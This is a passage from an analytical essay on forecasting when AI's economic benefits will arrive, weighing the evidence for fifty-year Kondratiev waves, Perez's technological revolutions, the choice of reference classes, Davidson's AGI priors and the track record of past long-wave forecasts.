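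Four kinds of delay probably belong mostly to the part that AI can't speed up:

- *Capital turnover.* Owners like the one in the steam-driven example wait for their old factories to wear out, unless the gain from replacing them is large enough. If AI cut the running cost of the new electric factory from 75 cents to 65, the total would fall from 95 to 85, and the owner would abandon the steam-driven factory at once.
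- *Regulation.* AI can fill in the forms, but officials, courts and legislatures still have to decide. Governments can hurry when they want to, so this delay is partly a choice.
- *Trust.* To be 95 per cent sure that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases in a row without one. A busy hospital might see that many in a month, but for a rare disease it could take decades.
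- *Physical trials.* A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. AI can choose better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail, but patients don't age any faster. Chan and colleagues add that someone still has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time.

The formula also assumes that the delays come one after another, but in practice they overlap. If firms spent 24 years learning to use a technology while waiting 40 years for their old factories to wear out, faster learning alone would save no time.

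In their histories of electricity, Devine and David explain why its economic benefits were delayed but don't estimate how many years each cause added, so any figure for the share of that work AI could speed up is a guess. Electricity took between 25 and 53 years to deliver those benefits, depending on the starting date. If AI faced the same delays from 2022 and did 60 per cent of the work ten times faster, its benefits would arrive between about 2034 and 2046. With a share of 30 per cent, the dates would be 2040 to 2061, and with 90 per cent they would be 2027 to 2032.

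## Do the data show a regular interval?

Economists have looked for a fifty-year pattern in prices and output, in lists of innovations, and in physical quantities such as energy use. Some found waves of about that length, but their results depend heavily on how they prepared the data, and nobody has shown convincingly that the waves recur at a fixed interval.

### Why a fifty-year cycle is hard to detect

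A regular interval is hard to establish from a few repetitions. Annual estimates of world output go back to 1870, so they cover only about three fifty-year cycles. Silverberg thinks identifying a cycle of that length takes at least 100 to 200 years of annual data, and even 200 years would contain only four cycles.

Output also grows, so researchers have to remove the long-run trend before they can see any waves. This step can create a wave by itself. Suppose an economy grows by 1 per cent a year for fifty years and then by 3 per cent a year for the next fifty. A researcher who fits one constant growth rate to the whole century will find output above the trend at the start, below it in the middle and above it again at the end. That looks like a complete cycle, although growth changed only once. Kondratiev used more elaborate curves, and different ones for different series. Silverberg warns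 that a researcher can produce almost any long cycle with a flexible enough curve.

Many economists now study yearly growth rates instead of levels to avoid fitting a trend. Silverberg thinks this avoids the problem. But Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, suspects that using growth rates also produced a false cycle, the swing of 15 to 25 years that some economists see in American growth.

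Smoothing is another source of false cycles. Kondratiev replaced each year's figure with the average of the nine years centred on it, to remove ordinary business cycles. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky, a statistician at Kondratiev's institute, showed that averaging can turn random numbers into convincing waves. Neighbouring nine-year averages share eight of their nine figures, so they are nearly equal, and one unusually good year raises nine averages in a row. Repeated averaging can produce waves of any length. Silverberg thinks at least one modern study of long waves, by the geographer Brian Berry, contains false cycles of this kind.

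Spectral analysis doesn't need smoothing. It splits a series into waves of many lengths and measures how much of the variation each one accounts for, so a strong fifty-year cycle would show up as a tall peak at fifty years. In 1966 the economist Clive Granger found that economic series typically have no such peaks, and that longer waves account for more of the variation than shorter ones. If so, the longest wave that researchers find will depend on how much data they have. Silverberg suggests that with much longer records they would find much longer waves, and that fifty years may be the limit of what the present data can show.

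In 1992 the economic historian Rainer Metz reported long waves in the output of eight European countries and in an index of world production, but he later renounced these findings as the methods changed. Metz, Bismans and Damaso write in *Méthodes de recherche sur les fluctuations longues* that whether long waves exist depends mainly on the statistical method used.

### Prices and output

Long waves are easiest to see in prices before the Second World War. In *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, Korotayev and Tsirel (2010) accept that there is broad support for long waves in prewar prices, but note that the pattern disappears from prices after the war. Some early writers attributed the price waves to inflation caused by major wars. If they were right, the waves would not be evidence about technology.

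Korotayev and Tsirel looked for the wave in the growth of world output from 1871 to 2007, and tried four versions of the figures:

- *Original figures.* They found a cycle of 52 to 53 years, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation and was no stronger than chance would produce.
- *World wars smoothed out.* They replaced growth in the war years and just after with its average. The cycle then accounted for at most 8 per cent of the variation, and was still not statistically significant.
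- *All of 1914 to 1946 replaced, in two ways.* They set growth in every one of these years to 1.5 per cent, the average for the period, and then to 3.2 per cent, the average for the whole record. The cycle now stood out, though a random series would still produce one this strong 6 or 7 per cent of the time.

The last two versions also contained a wave of about 17 years, a third of the length of the longer one. When Korotayev and Tsirel treated the two as a single pattern, the chance of a false alarm fell to between 4 and 5 per cent, just below the usual 5 per cent limit.

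They replaced those years because the wars and the Great Depression caused the largest swings in the record and could hide a weaker cycle. But the replaced years make up almost a quarter of the record and include the depression that long-wave theories are supposed to explain. That leaves 43 years before 1914, less than one full cycle, and 61 years after 1946, barely more than one. Trying four versions of the data and then combining two waves also makes a chance result more likely than the final figure implies.

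They also offer a simpler comparison. World output grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1876 to 1894, 2.6 per cent from 1895 to 1913, 1.5 per cent from 1914 to 1946, 4.8 per cent from 1947 to 1973, 3.1 per cent from 1974 to 1991 and 3.5 per cent from 1992 to 2007. Fast and slow periods alternate, but some alternation is likely because earlier writers had placed the boundaries where they thought the economy turned. Growth was also faster in the "slow" period from 1974 to 1991 than in the "fast" period from 1895 to 1913.

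Before 1876 the pattern is reversed. Growth should have been faster from 1851 to 1875 than in the next two decades, but it was slower. Korotayev and Tsirel attribute this to the Taiping Rebellion and the collapse of the Chinese economy, and they find the expected pattern when they look only at Western countries. This explanation is plausible, but the theory is based on so few cycles that a few exceptions would undermine it. They also could not tell from the fitted wave whether the 2008 crisis had started a downswing or was only a dip in an upswing.

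*A Wavelet Investigation of Periodic Long Swings in the Economy* (Focacci, 2023) later contradicted them. It used wavelet analysis, which can detect a cycle even if its strength or length changes over time, and found no coherent periodicity in most of Kondratiev's original series or in any of Focacci's own series for output per person. The paper tested individual countries, so it could have missed a cycle in world output. *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* (Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina, 2020) does report a cycle in world output, but says that developing countries now produce it, whereas the richest countries used to. This does not fit well with the idea that new technology drives the cycle, because most new technology still starts in rich countries.

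*Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France* defends long waves differently, arguing that spectral analysis can neither prove nor refute them because it looks for regular movements and a cycle need not be regular to exist. Schumpeter gave much the same defense of his own waves, but we can't use an irregular wave to predict the date of the next revolution.

### Lists of innovations

Growth has many causes besides technology, so some researchers count basic innovations instead. They use experts' lists of important innovations and when each first reached the market. Both the choice of innovations and their dates are matters of judgement. One expert may date the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing.

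Even a good list of innovations will show some bunching by chance. If innovations arrive at random at an average rate of one a year (a Poisson process), about 37 per cent of years will have none, 37 per cent will have one and 26 per cent will have two or more. To show that innovations really cluster, a researcher has to find more bunching than chance would produce.

Kleinknecht thinks the data show a regular interval. He combined three lists, counting an innovation once for each list that included it, and compared periods of roughly 20 to 35 years. On one of the lists, the average was 0.9 innovations a year from 1861 to 1881, 1.8 from 1881 to 1901, 0.8 from 1901 to 1927 and 1.4 from 1927 to 1962. By his test, each change was too large to be chance. He found a similar but weaker pattern in a separate collection of breakthrough patents, and no waves before the middle of the nineteenth century.

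Silverberg has two objections to tests of this kind. They assume that yearly counts follow a bell curve, which is wrong for counts this small. They also compare periods that researchers set by shifting the dates of economic waves by some number of years, which can pick out years that happened to have high or low counts. Kleinknecht shifted his periods by 12 years and got similar results with shifts of 10 and 15, which partly answers the second objection.

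Even if Kleinknecht is right about the waves, his data don't help predict when the next one would begin. His two busy periods began in 1881 and 1927, which gives only one interval, of 46 years. He accepts that no statistical test can prove from so few waves that they recur regularly, and he leaves the proof to theory.

Silverberg and the economist Bart Verspagen used methods designed for counts. They merged two of the lists, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date given for it. They fitted Poisson regressions, in which the average number of innovations per year can change over time. Innovations became more frequent over the two centuries, and they clustered more than a Poisson process would explain. But the clusters didn't come at regular intervals, and a busy year didn't make the following years busier. This is the weakest form of clustering, in which some years have unusually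 many innovations but nobody can predict which years.

De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same merged list. It covers 1764 to 1976 and has between zero and eight innovations a year. They modelled the average number in year t as

exp(a + b·t + the sum of c·sin(2πt/C) + d·cos(2πt/C) over all cycles)

Here a and b describe a steadily rising trend, C is the length of a cycle, and c and d set its height and timing. They tried every length from 1 to 66 years, one at a time, and kept the five that stood out. The table gives each cycle's p-value, which is how often chance alone should produce a cycle that fits at least as well. The last column multiplies the p-value by 66, a rough and rather strict correction for testing 66 lengths.

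| Cycle length | p-value | Corrected for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.008 | 0.54 |
| 13 years | 0.112 | no evidence |
| 24 years | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| 34 years | 0.341 | no evidence |
| 61 years | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

Only the 61-year cycle passes the usual test with the correction, and two of the five cycles fail even without it. De Groot and Franses keep those two because changing any one cycle's length did not improve the fit.

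That cycle is the best evidence for regularity in the innovation data, but it may be an artifact of the trend that De Groot and Franses fitted. They assumed that the rate of innovation rose by the same percentage every year, whereas Silverberg and Verspagen had found that a more complex trend fitted better. Fitting too simple a trend leaves a long wave behind, as in the example of the economy that changed speed once. De Groot and Franses's p-values are probably also too low, because their plain Poisson model doesn't account for the extra random bunching that Silverberg and Verspagen found.

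Their combined pattern is also hard to match with the economy. Up to about 1850, innovation was lowest when the long wave was lowest, but from 1883 it was highest at those points. They found this reversal surprising and admit that they have too few cycles to know which relationship will continue. They also note that their cycle lengths are close to Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it, such as 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and 55. This probably means little, because people can easily find a pattern in five numbers.

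### Energy use and infrastructure

The physicist Theodore Modis distrusts both money and lists of innovations as measures, and prefers things that people can measure exactly. In *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle* (2024), he fitted an S-shaped curve to American energy use since 1850. Actual use moved above and below the curve by as much as 20 per cent, in a wave that repeated about every 56 years. A perfectly regular wave explained 39 per cent of the pattern in total American energy use, 62 per cent in electricity and 51 per cent in world energy use per person.

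These percentages are less impressive than they look. An S-curve fitted to a long record has to pass above the data in some periods and below them in others, so slow swings around it are almost inevitable. Modis then fitted a regular wave of suitable length and timing to these swings, in a record long enough for only three waves. His American wave also had to run seven years ahead of his world wave.

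He found waves of 54 to 56 years in many other things, including bank failures, murders, deaths from cirrhosis, strong Atlantic hurricanes, sunspots and the share of Nobel prizes won by women. He takes this as support for the cycle, and suggests the cycle might come from the climate or the length of an active human life. These results could equally mean that his method finds a wave in almost anything.

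His graph of British wholesale prices gives some reason to think so. He averaged prices over 27 years and compared the result with a 55-year average. The shorter average removes quick fluctuations and the longer one removes very slow ones, which leaves mostly waves of about 35 to 80 years, whatever the original series looked like. The graph shows smooth waves that average 55.8 years, but a regular wave of that length explains only 8 per cent of their variation.

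Modis acknowledges these weaknesses. He compared 25,000 random series with the sunspot record, and 2.5 per cent of them had a correlation of at least 0.45 in absolute value, not far below the average of 0.58 in his own graphs. He adds that chance matches would be more common for series with only two or three waves, as several of his have. He still finds the graphs visually compelling but calls all the confidence levels poor by scientific standards.

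From 1990 onward, American energy use no longer matches the 56-year wave in timing or size. Modis suggests that the cycle may be fading, perhaps because people who know about it change their behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the wave matched the earlier data well because he and others had fitted it to those data.

The most regular spacing comes from American transport. *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 1991) fits S-curves to the length of canals, railways and paved roads. Each network grew fastest at the midpoint of its curve. The midpoints came exactly 55 years apart, in 1836 for canals, 1891 for railways and 1946 for roads.

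But three networks give only two gaps. If each gap were equally likely to be any length from 30 to 80 years, two gaps would be within a year of each other about 4 per cent of the time. That would be mildly surprising if these were the only possible networks to choose, but Grubler and Nakicenovic could also have used telegraph lines, pipelines or air routes. The midpoint for roads was also partly a forecast, because the network was still growing and they had to estimate its final size. They describe their evidence as a set of observations and don't try to establish a cause.

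### An interval from Perez's dates

Most people who say that a revolution is due rely on a list such as Perez's rather than on any of these tests. The gaps between her surges are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 13.4. If we assume that the gaps are independent of one another and follow a bell curve, a standard formula gives a prediction interval for the next one:

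next gap = m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the mean gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of gaps. The 1/n term allows for error in the mean. The multiplier t rises with the confidence the forecaster wants, and is larger when there are few gaps because they give only a rough estimate of the spread. With four gaps, t is 1.64 for 80 per cent confidence and 3.18 for 95 per cent.

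The last surge started in 1971, with the microprocessor, and the central estimate for the start of the next is 2021. The 80 per cent interval extends 24.5 years on either side, from about 1997 to 2046. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 1973 to about 2069. These dates are for the start of a surge, not for its economic benefits.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the five dates as measurements, but Perez chose them in hindsight from many events that could have marked the start of each surge. Dating the computer age from the transistor, in 1947, would make the mean gap 44 years and put the next revolution in 1991. Perez was also working in a tradition that already expected revolutions every 50 or 60 years, which may have made dates that fit that spacing more convincing to her.

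Forecasters also lack the hindsight that helps identify which event started a surge. In 1908 nobody could know that the Model T would matter more than the aeroplane or the radio. If a new surge has started since 1971, we may not agree on its first event for decades.

### Is the next revolution due?

Calling a revolution "due" implies that it becomes more likely the longer we wait. That is true of periodic processes, such as buses that run roughly on time. But in a memoryless process, the wait so far makes no difference. For example, someone who has rolled a die twenty times without a six still has a one-in-six chance on the next roll.

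If revolutions are memoryless and come once every fifty years on average, the chance of at least one in any decade is

1 − e^(−10/50) = 18 per cent

The table compares this with the chance under regular gaps, using the same assumptions as the prediction interval. In each row, no new revolution has started since 1971.

| Decade beginning | Regular gaps | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 2% | 18% |
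| 2001 | 16% | 18% |
| 2026 | 49% | 18% |

So the time since the last revolution is quite useful for predicting when the next will come if the gaps are regular, but it doesn't help at all if the process is memoryless.

Taken at face value, Perez's dates favour regular gaps. Four gaps from a memoryless process would be as even as hers only about 2 per cent of the time. But people who list revolutions tend to merge technologies that arrive close together, as Perez does with steel and electricity, and this removes the short gaps that a memoryless process would produce. If a writer never accepts a gap of less than 25 years, random arrivals with the same average gap would be this even about 16 per cent of the time. Her dates are therefore weak evidence for a regular interval, especially since she expected the gaps to be similar.

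The long wait since 1971 doesn't settle the question either, because a wait of at least 55 years has a probability of about 38 per cent with regular gaps and 33 per cent without memory. Counting the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as the next start would favour regular gaps. The release came a year after the central estimate, and a start in 2022 would be about three times as likely with regular gaps as without memory. But this is weak evidence if the forecaster chose ChatGPT, rather than some earlier or later event, because it fitted.

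The innovation data suggest that there is no regular interval, since the clusters Silverberg and Verspagen found were unpredictable. However, individual innovations are much smaller than Perez's revolutions, which could still be more regular. The record contains so few cycles that tests could easily miss a roughly regular interval.

The evidence therefore leans towards the memoryless model without ruling out some regularity. A forecaster who gives regular gaps a one-in-four chance would put the probability of a new revolution starting in the next decade at about 26 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under the memoryless model alone. Both figures assume that revolutions come every fifty years on average. Under the memoryless model, four gaps are consistent with an average of anything from one revolution every 23 years to one every 183, so the probability for a decade could be anywhere from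 about 5 to 35 per cent.

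## Which past events to compare AI with, and from what date

Suppose every major technology took 40 years to raise productivity, roughly the time from Edison's light bulb to the American productivity boom of the 1920s. To predict when AI will do the same, a forecaster would still have to decide when AI began. The table adds 40 years to four possible starting dates.

| Starting event | Year | Plus 40 years |
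|---|---|---|
| A workshop at Dartmouth College founds AI as a research field | 1956 | 1996 |
| Intel introduces the microprocessor | 1971 | 2011 |
| A deep neural network wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 2012 | 2052 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2022 | 2062 |

The results are up to 66 years apart. By comparison, the usual disagreements about when electricity began change its lag by only 28 years.

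Two of the four predicted dates have passed. American productivity growth rose around 1996, but this is usually credited to computers and the internet rather than AI. In 2011 growth was weak. A forecaster today would drop both rows, but only because their predictions turned out wrong. In 1990, 1956 would have seemed a sensible starting date. The rows for 2012 and 2022 remain because nobody can check their predictions yet.

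### Fifth revolution or sixth?

The choice between 1971 and 2022 depends partly on whether AI has started a technological revolution of its own. In a 2024 article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, Carlota Perez described AI as part of a "larger, more mature technological revolution that began a half-century ago". She accepts that AI will transform or eliminate whole industries, but she reserves the term "technological revolution" for a whole system of revolutionary technologies. In her account, the computer revolution began with microprocessors and software, continued with the internet, and has now reached AI.

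Carlota Perez counts electricity as part of the revolution in steel and heavy engineering, because electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. She does so even though electricity looked like a revolution of its own when it lit cities, ran trams and reorganised factories. She similarly treats AI as part of the computing revolution, because it needs the internet, which needs microprocessors. Wladawsky-Berger, who summarises this argument, adds that she expects a sixth revolution, perhaps from AI combined with biotechnology and new materials.

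Dependence alone can't settle the question, though. Computers need electricity, and Perez still counts them as a separate revolution. She gave better criteria in an interview with Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*. A set of technologies is a revolution if:

- it can raise productivity and cut costs across the economy;
- its technologies share knowledge and skills, so that progress in one helps the others;
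- it provides a new infrastructure that greatly expands markets, as canals, railways and the internet did.

Perez used these criteria to explain why green technology is not a revolution. Being an expert in solar power doesn't make someone an expert in wind, whereas skills in electronics, software, the internet and AI reinforce one another. She called AI "the latest addition" to the information revolution. Her criteria support this fairly well, because AI draws on the same skills as the rest of computing and people use it over the existing internet. The enormous new data centres are a possible counterargument, but they look more like an extension of the old network than a new one.

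The case for a sixth revolution relies on how AI spreads. *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines AI patents from 2000 to 2016. Patenting accelerated and spread from the core computer industries to services. Young and small applicants gained ground on established ones, and AI led to further inventions. Earlier technological revolutions had started in the same way. But the paper concludes only that AI may bring a new paradigm or at least a radical change within the existing one. Perez could accept the weaker conclusion, since she counts AI as part of the computer revolution. She counts the internet as part of it too, although the internet would probably have passed the same tests in the 1990s.

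The writer John Battelle, quoted on Carlota Perez's website, says people have also asked whether cryptocurrencies, the metaverse and quantum computing marked the start of a new age. AI is a much stronger candidate than any of these, but these examples show how easily people see a new revolution in the latest technology.

AI's broad benefits should come sooner if Perez is right that AI is part of the computer revolution rather than a new one. A sixth revolution would first need two or three decades of installation, but the computer revolution has largely been through that stage, so the benefits could begin once governments and firms adapt. That could happen in the 2030s, or much later. Perez told Lebdioui that both the installation period and the turning point have lasted longer this time than in any earlier revolution. Since meeting her in 2005, Wladawsky-Berger has occasionally asked her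 when deployment would begin, and she has always answered that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened.

Her comparison with electricity allows for a longer wait. She places electricity in the surge that began in 1875, but its big productivity gains in factories came after 1919, when the next surge, based on cars and oil, was already 11 years old. If AI follows the same course, its largest gains might come only after a sixth revolution has begun.

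### Counting from the same stage

Counting from the same stage in both technologies helps in choosing a starting date. Electricity's 40-year lag runs from a working light bulb to the productivity boom. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop produced nothing that anyone could buy, so adding the same 40 years to that date makes little sense. A better match for Dartmouth is Michael Faraday's discovery in 1831 that a moving magnet can generate a current, which came 88 years before the boom.

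The next table matches four stages in this way and takes 1919 as the start of electricity's boom. The last row uses Jovanovic and Rousseau's one-per-cent rule and, for AI, the estimate that AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of American working hours in August 2024.

| Stage | Electricity | Lag to 1919 | AI | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research begins | 1831, Faraday's discovery | 88 years | 1956, Dartmouth | 2044 |
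| Convincing demonstration | 1879, Edison's bulb | 40 years | 2012, image recognition | 2052 |
| Service to the public | 1882, Pearl Street | 37 years | 2022, ChatGPT | 2059 |
| About 1% of use | 1894, factory horsepower | 25 years | 2024, working hours | 2049 |

The dates now fall within 15 years of one another instead of 66, which is an improvement, but the choice of pairs is still a matter of judgement. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment began using an AI program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed. If XCON is paired with Edison's bulb, the gains should have come in 2020. Perez compares microprocessors with steel, which gives another pair. Carnegie's steelworks opened 44 years before 1919, so the gains should have come 44 years after the microprocessor, in 2015.

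Matching the stages also does nothing to show that electricity is the right precedent.

### Two dozen technologies or two revolutions?

Forecasters who count events instead of measuring lags have a similar problem. They get their base rate from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and the rate depends heavily on which class they choose.

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies. The list starts with the domestication of plants, around 9000 BC, and ends with nanotechnology, which they expected to arrive this century. Of the 23 that had arrived by 2000, 13 date from the late eighteenth century or later. They include the railway, the aeroplane and the internet, but also ways of organising work, such as the factory system and lean production.

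A much smaller class contains only the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the two great changes in how people produce things. The table shows the average time between events in each class and, assuming events arrive at random, the chance of at least one in any given decade.

| Class | Events | Average gap | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list since 9000 BC | 23 | about 480 years | 2% |
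| The same list since about 1775 | 13 | about 17 years | 44% |
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions since 9000 BC | 2 | about 5,500 years | 0.2% |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest. Even with a single list, the chance rises from 2 to 44 per cent if the count starts in 1775. Major technologies may really have become that much more frequent, but people also remember recent technologies better. The list includes lean production, for example, which a list made in the year 12000 might well leave out.

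Which past events to compare AI with depends on the size of the change being forecast. AI is arguably already here as a technology on the scale of the railway or the internet, and we can't use the rate at which such technologies arrive to predict when one of them will produce its benefits. For a change as large as the industrial revolution, there are only two past events to count.

Counting ancient years the same as modern ones is also misleading, because technology changed so slowly then. Tom Davidson weights each year by how much technology advanced in it. By this measure, progress over the almost 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 equals 139 years of progress at the pace of 1956 to 2020. He assumes that two transformative events have occurred, and puts the chance of another at less than 1 in 130 a year at the modern pace. That is up to 7 per cent a decade, about 40 times the figure in the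 table.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

This estimate comes from Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021), which sets out his choice of starting date and reference class. He estimated the probability that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He was therefore forecasting when AGI would arrive, not its economic effect.

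Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI did not exist yet. He asked what this person should have believed in 2021.

A classic answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures in a row. If each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failure, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by 2036.

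Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the very first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years. He therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next year is then

1/(N + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

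m/(N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent by 2036. (The full model has another setting for how quickly failure should lower the estimate, but it makes little difference within the range he finds reasonable.)

The starting date matters much less here than when we add a fixed lag, because it only changes n, the number of failures. If serious research began in 2000 instead of 1956, the result rises from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2 per cent, but giving the ancient years their smaller weights raises it to about 3 per cent.

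The value of N matters far more. Changing it from 1,000 to 100 raises the result from 1.5 to 8.9 per cent. Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most |
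| Developments that transformed work and society | Two past events | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies in progress in 2020 | About ten, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved per year | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson admits that none of these is very good evidence. For example, a list of 11 successes leaves out the fields that failed, and he could adjust for this only roughly. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice.

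He then tried counting effort instead of years. If each 1 per cent increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as an attempt, the central estimate rises to 8 per cent, because the field has grown unusually fast. Counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest system gives 15 per cent. He combined the three versions, with a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs he considers plausible give 1 to 18 per cent by 2036. He chose the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to enter their own.

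Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Davidson's model with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the model useless. Another replied that Davidson had relaxed this assumption in some versions and found that it made little difference, since the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes used to set it. This is a fair defence, but it means that the mathematics adds little to the choice of reference class.

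A more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left AI's capabilities out of the model. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, the simplest version, with N still at 300, will give only a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI in the following ten years, however much AI has improved since 2020. Davidson knew many people would consider AI's capabilities the most important evidence, and meant his result as a starting point for them to adjust.

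His own later work shows how large the adjustment can be. In 2021 he gave AGI only a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. In 2023 he published a model based on computing power and AI's ability to speed up its own development. Its median date for AGI was 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which adds that even this now feels late.

### A dispute about history

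Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future are largely disputes about how technology changes over time, and much less about the technology itself. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view, the two camps differ on three questions that science can't settle:

- Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could we recognise it?
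- Over what stretch of time does it make sense to make predictions about technology?
- Will innovation keep accelerating, stay roughly steady or slow down as bottlenecks build up?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, the physicist who found 56-year waves in energy use, have long disagreed about how to read the same data. Modis supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil saw exponential growth that would continue, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve that would level off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so data from that part can't show which of them is right. Modis's own S-curves could also be wrong. From data for the early 2000s, he expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

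Fisher and Severini are right that people often choose a precedent because it fits what they already believe about progress. For example, two people could agree on everything AI can do today and still disagree about whether to start the comparison in 1971 or 2022.

But evidence bears on these disputes more than they claim. They themselves cite an empirical estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which bears directly on whether innovation will slow down. Their question about non-biological intelligence matters little for the economy. If a machine can do an accountant's work, firms can use it whether or not philosophers agree that it is intelligent.

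The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's economic impact to the next ten years. This short period let him estimate which tasks AI would take over and how much money that would save, without deciding whether AI is more like electricity or the industrial revolution.

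## How past forecasts of this kind turned out

Forecasters have used long waves and diffusion lags to predict economic change for more than sixty years, so many of the dates they predicted have passed. A fair test includes only forecasts that were published before the event, gave a date or a range of dates, and can be checked by other people. Two famous predictions, Paul David's about computers and Carlota Perez's about a coming golden age, had no date, so we can judge whether they were right about what would happen but not about when.

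None of the forecasters gave a probability. They used words such as "likely" or "could", so we can count hits and misses but can't measure calibration. One forecast, two economists' bet about American productivity in the 2020s, does have a probability, but it comes from users of a forecasting website.

### Mandel and Forrester on the post-war boom

In 1964 the Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel suggested that the postwar boom would end around 1965 or 1970. He assumed that each half of a long wave, rising or falling, lasted 25 to 30 years, and counted from 1940. At the time, many economists believed that governments had learned how to prevent long slumps.

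He was nearly right, since in Korotayev and Tsirel's figures the fast growth of world output lasted until 1973, three years past the later of his two dates. Grinin and Korotayev (2017), in *The future of the global economy*, put the end of that upswing between 1968 and 1974, which would make 1970 correct. But they give some other turning points ranges of 11 or 15 years, and it is fairly easy to forecast a date that falls within a range that wide.

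Mandel could not have used the same method to predict the next boom. He thought that a boom ends on its own, but that a slump ends only when something outside the ordinary workings of the economy, such as a war or the opening of new markets, revives profits. Dating the benefits of AI requires predicting an upturn, and Mandel, who made the best dated forecast of any long-wave writer, believed that only downturns were predictable.

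Jay Forrester, whose computer model had firms ordering too much equipment from one another, concluded in the 1970s that the United States was near the top of a long wave, with more factories and debt than it could support. In 1978 he told *Fortune* magazine that the country was heading for another depression, and he and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were still warning of one in the 1980s.

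In the severe recession of 1981 and 1982, unemployment reached almost 11 per cent, the highest since the 1930s. But it had been about 25 per cent in the Great Depression, and this time the economy recovered quickly and grew until 1990. Share prices crashed in October 1987 without causing even a mild recession.

Forrester and Mandel predicted parts of the same slowdown. Mandel did better largely because he claimed less. For his forecast to be right, unusually fast growth only had to end, whereas Forrester's required a collapse.

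### Mensch and Nefiodow on the next wave

Gerhard Mensch argued that depressions push firms into innovating, and in 1975 he used this to predict the next cluster of basic innovations. He expected about two thirds of the basic innovations of the second half of the twentieth century to come in the decade around 1989. Earlier clusters had peaked around 1825, 1885 and 1935, so he was placing the next one roughly half a century after the last.

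The claim that two thirds of the innovations come in 10 of the 50 years implies that the rate in that decade is eight times the rate in the other 40 years. In Kleinknecht's data, the busy periods had only about twice as many innovations per year as the quiet ones.

Some important technologies did reach the public in Mensch's decade, including the World Wide Web, the first digital mobile-phone network and the lithium-ion battery, all in 1991. But the jet airliner, nuclear power, the contraceptive pill, the integrated circuit, the communications satellite, the microprocessor and the personal computer all came earlier in the half-century. The merged list of innovations that De Groot and Franses used stops in 1976, so it can't settle whether Mensch was right, but a concentration as extreme as he expected would be hard to overlook.

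In his 1996 book on the sixth Kondratiev wave, the German economist Leo Nefiodow forecast that the wave would begin around the turn of the century, with health as its leading industry. He defined health broadly to include mental and social health, as well as biotechnology. He thought that each wave relieves whatever is holding society back most, and that by the 1990s this was the cost of illness, addiction, crime and other kinds of disorder.

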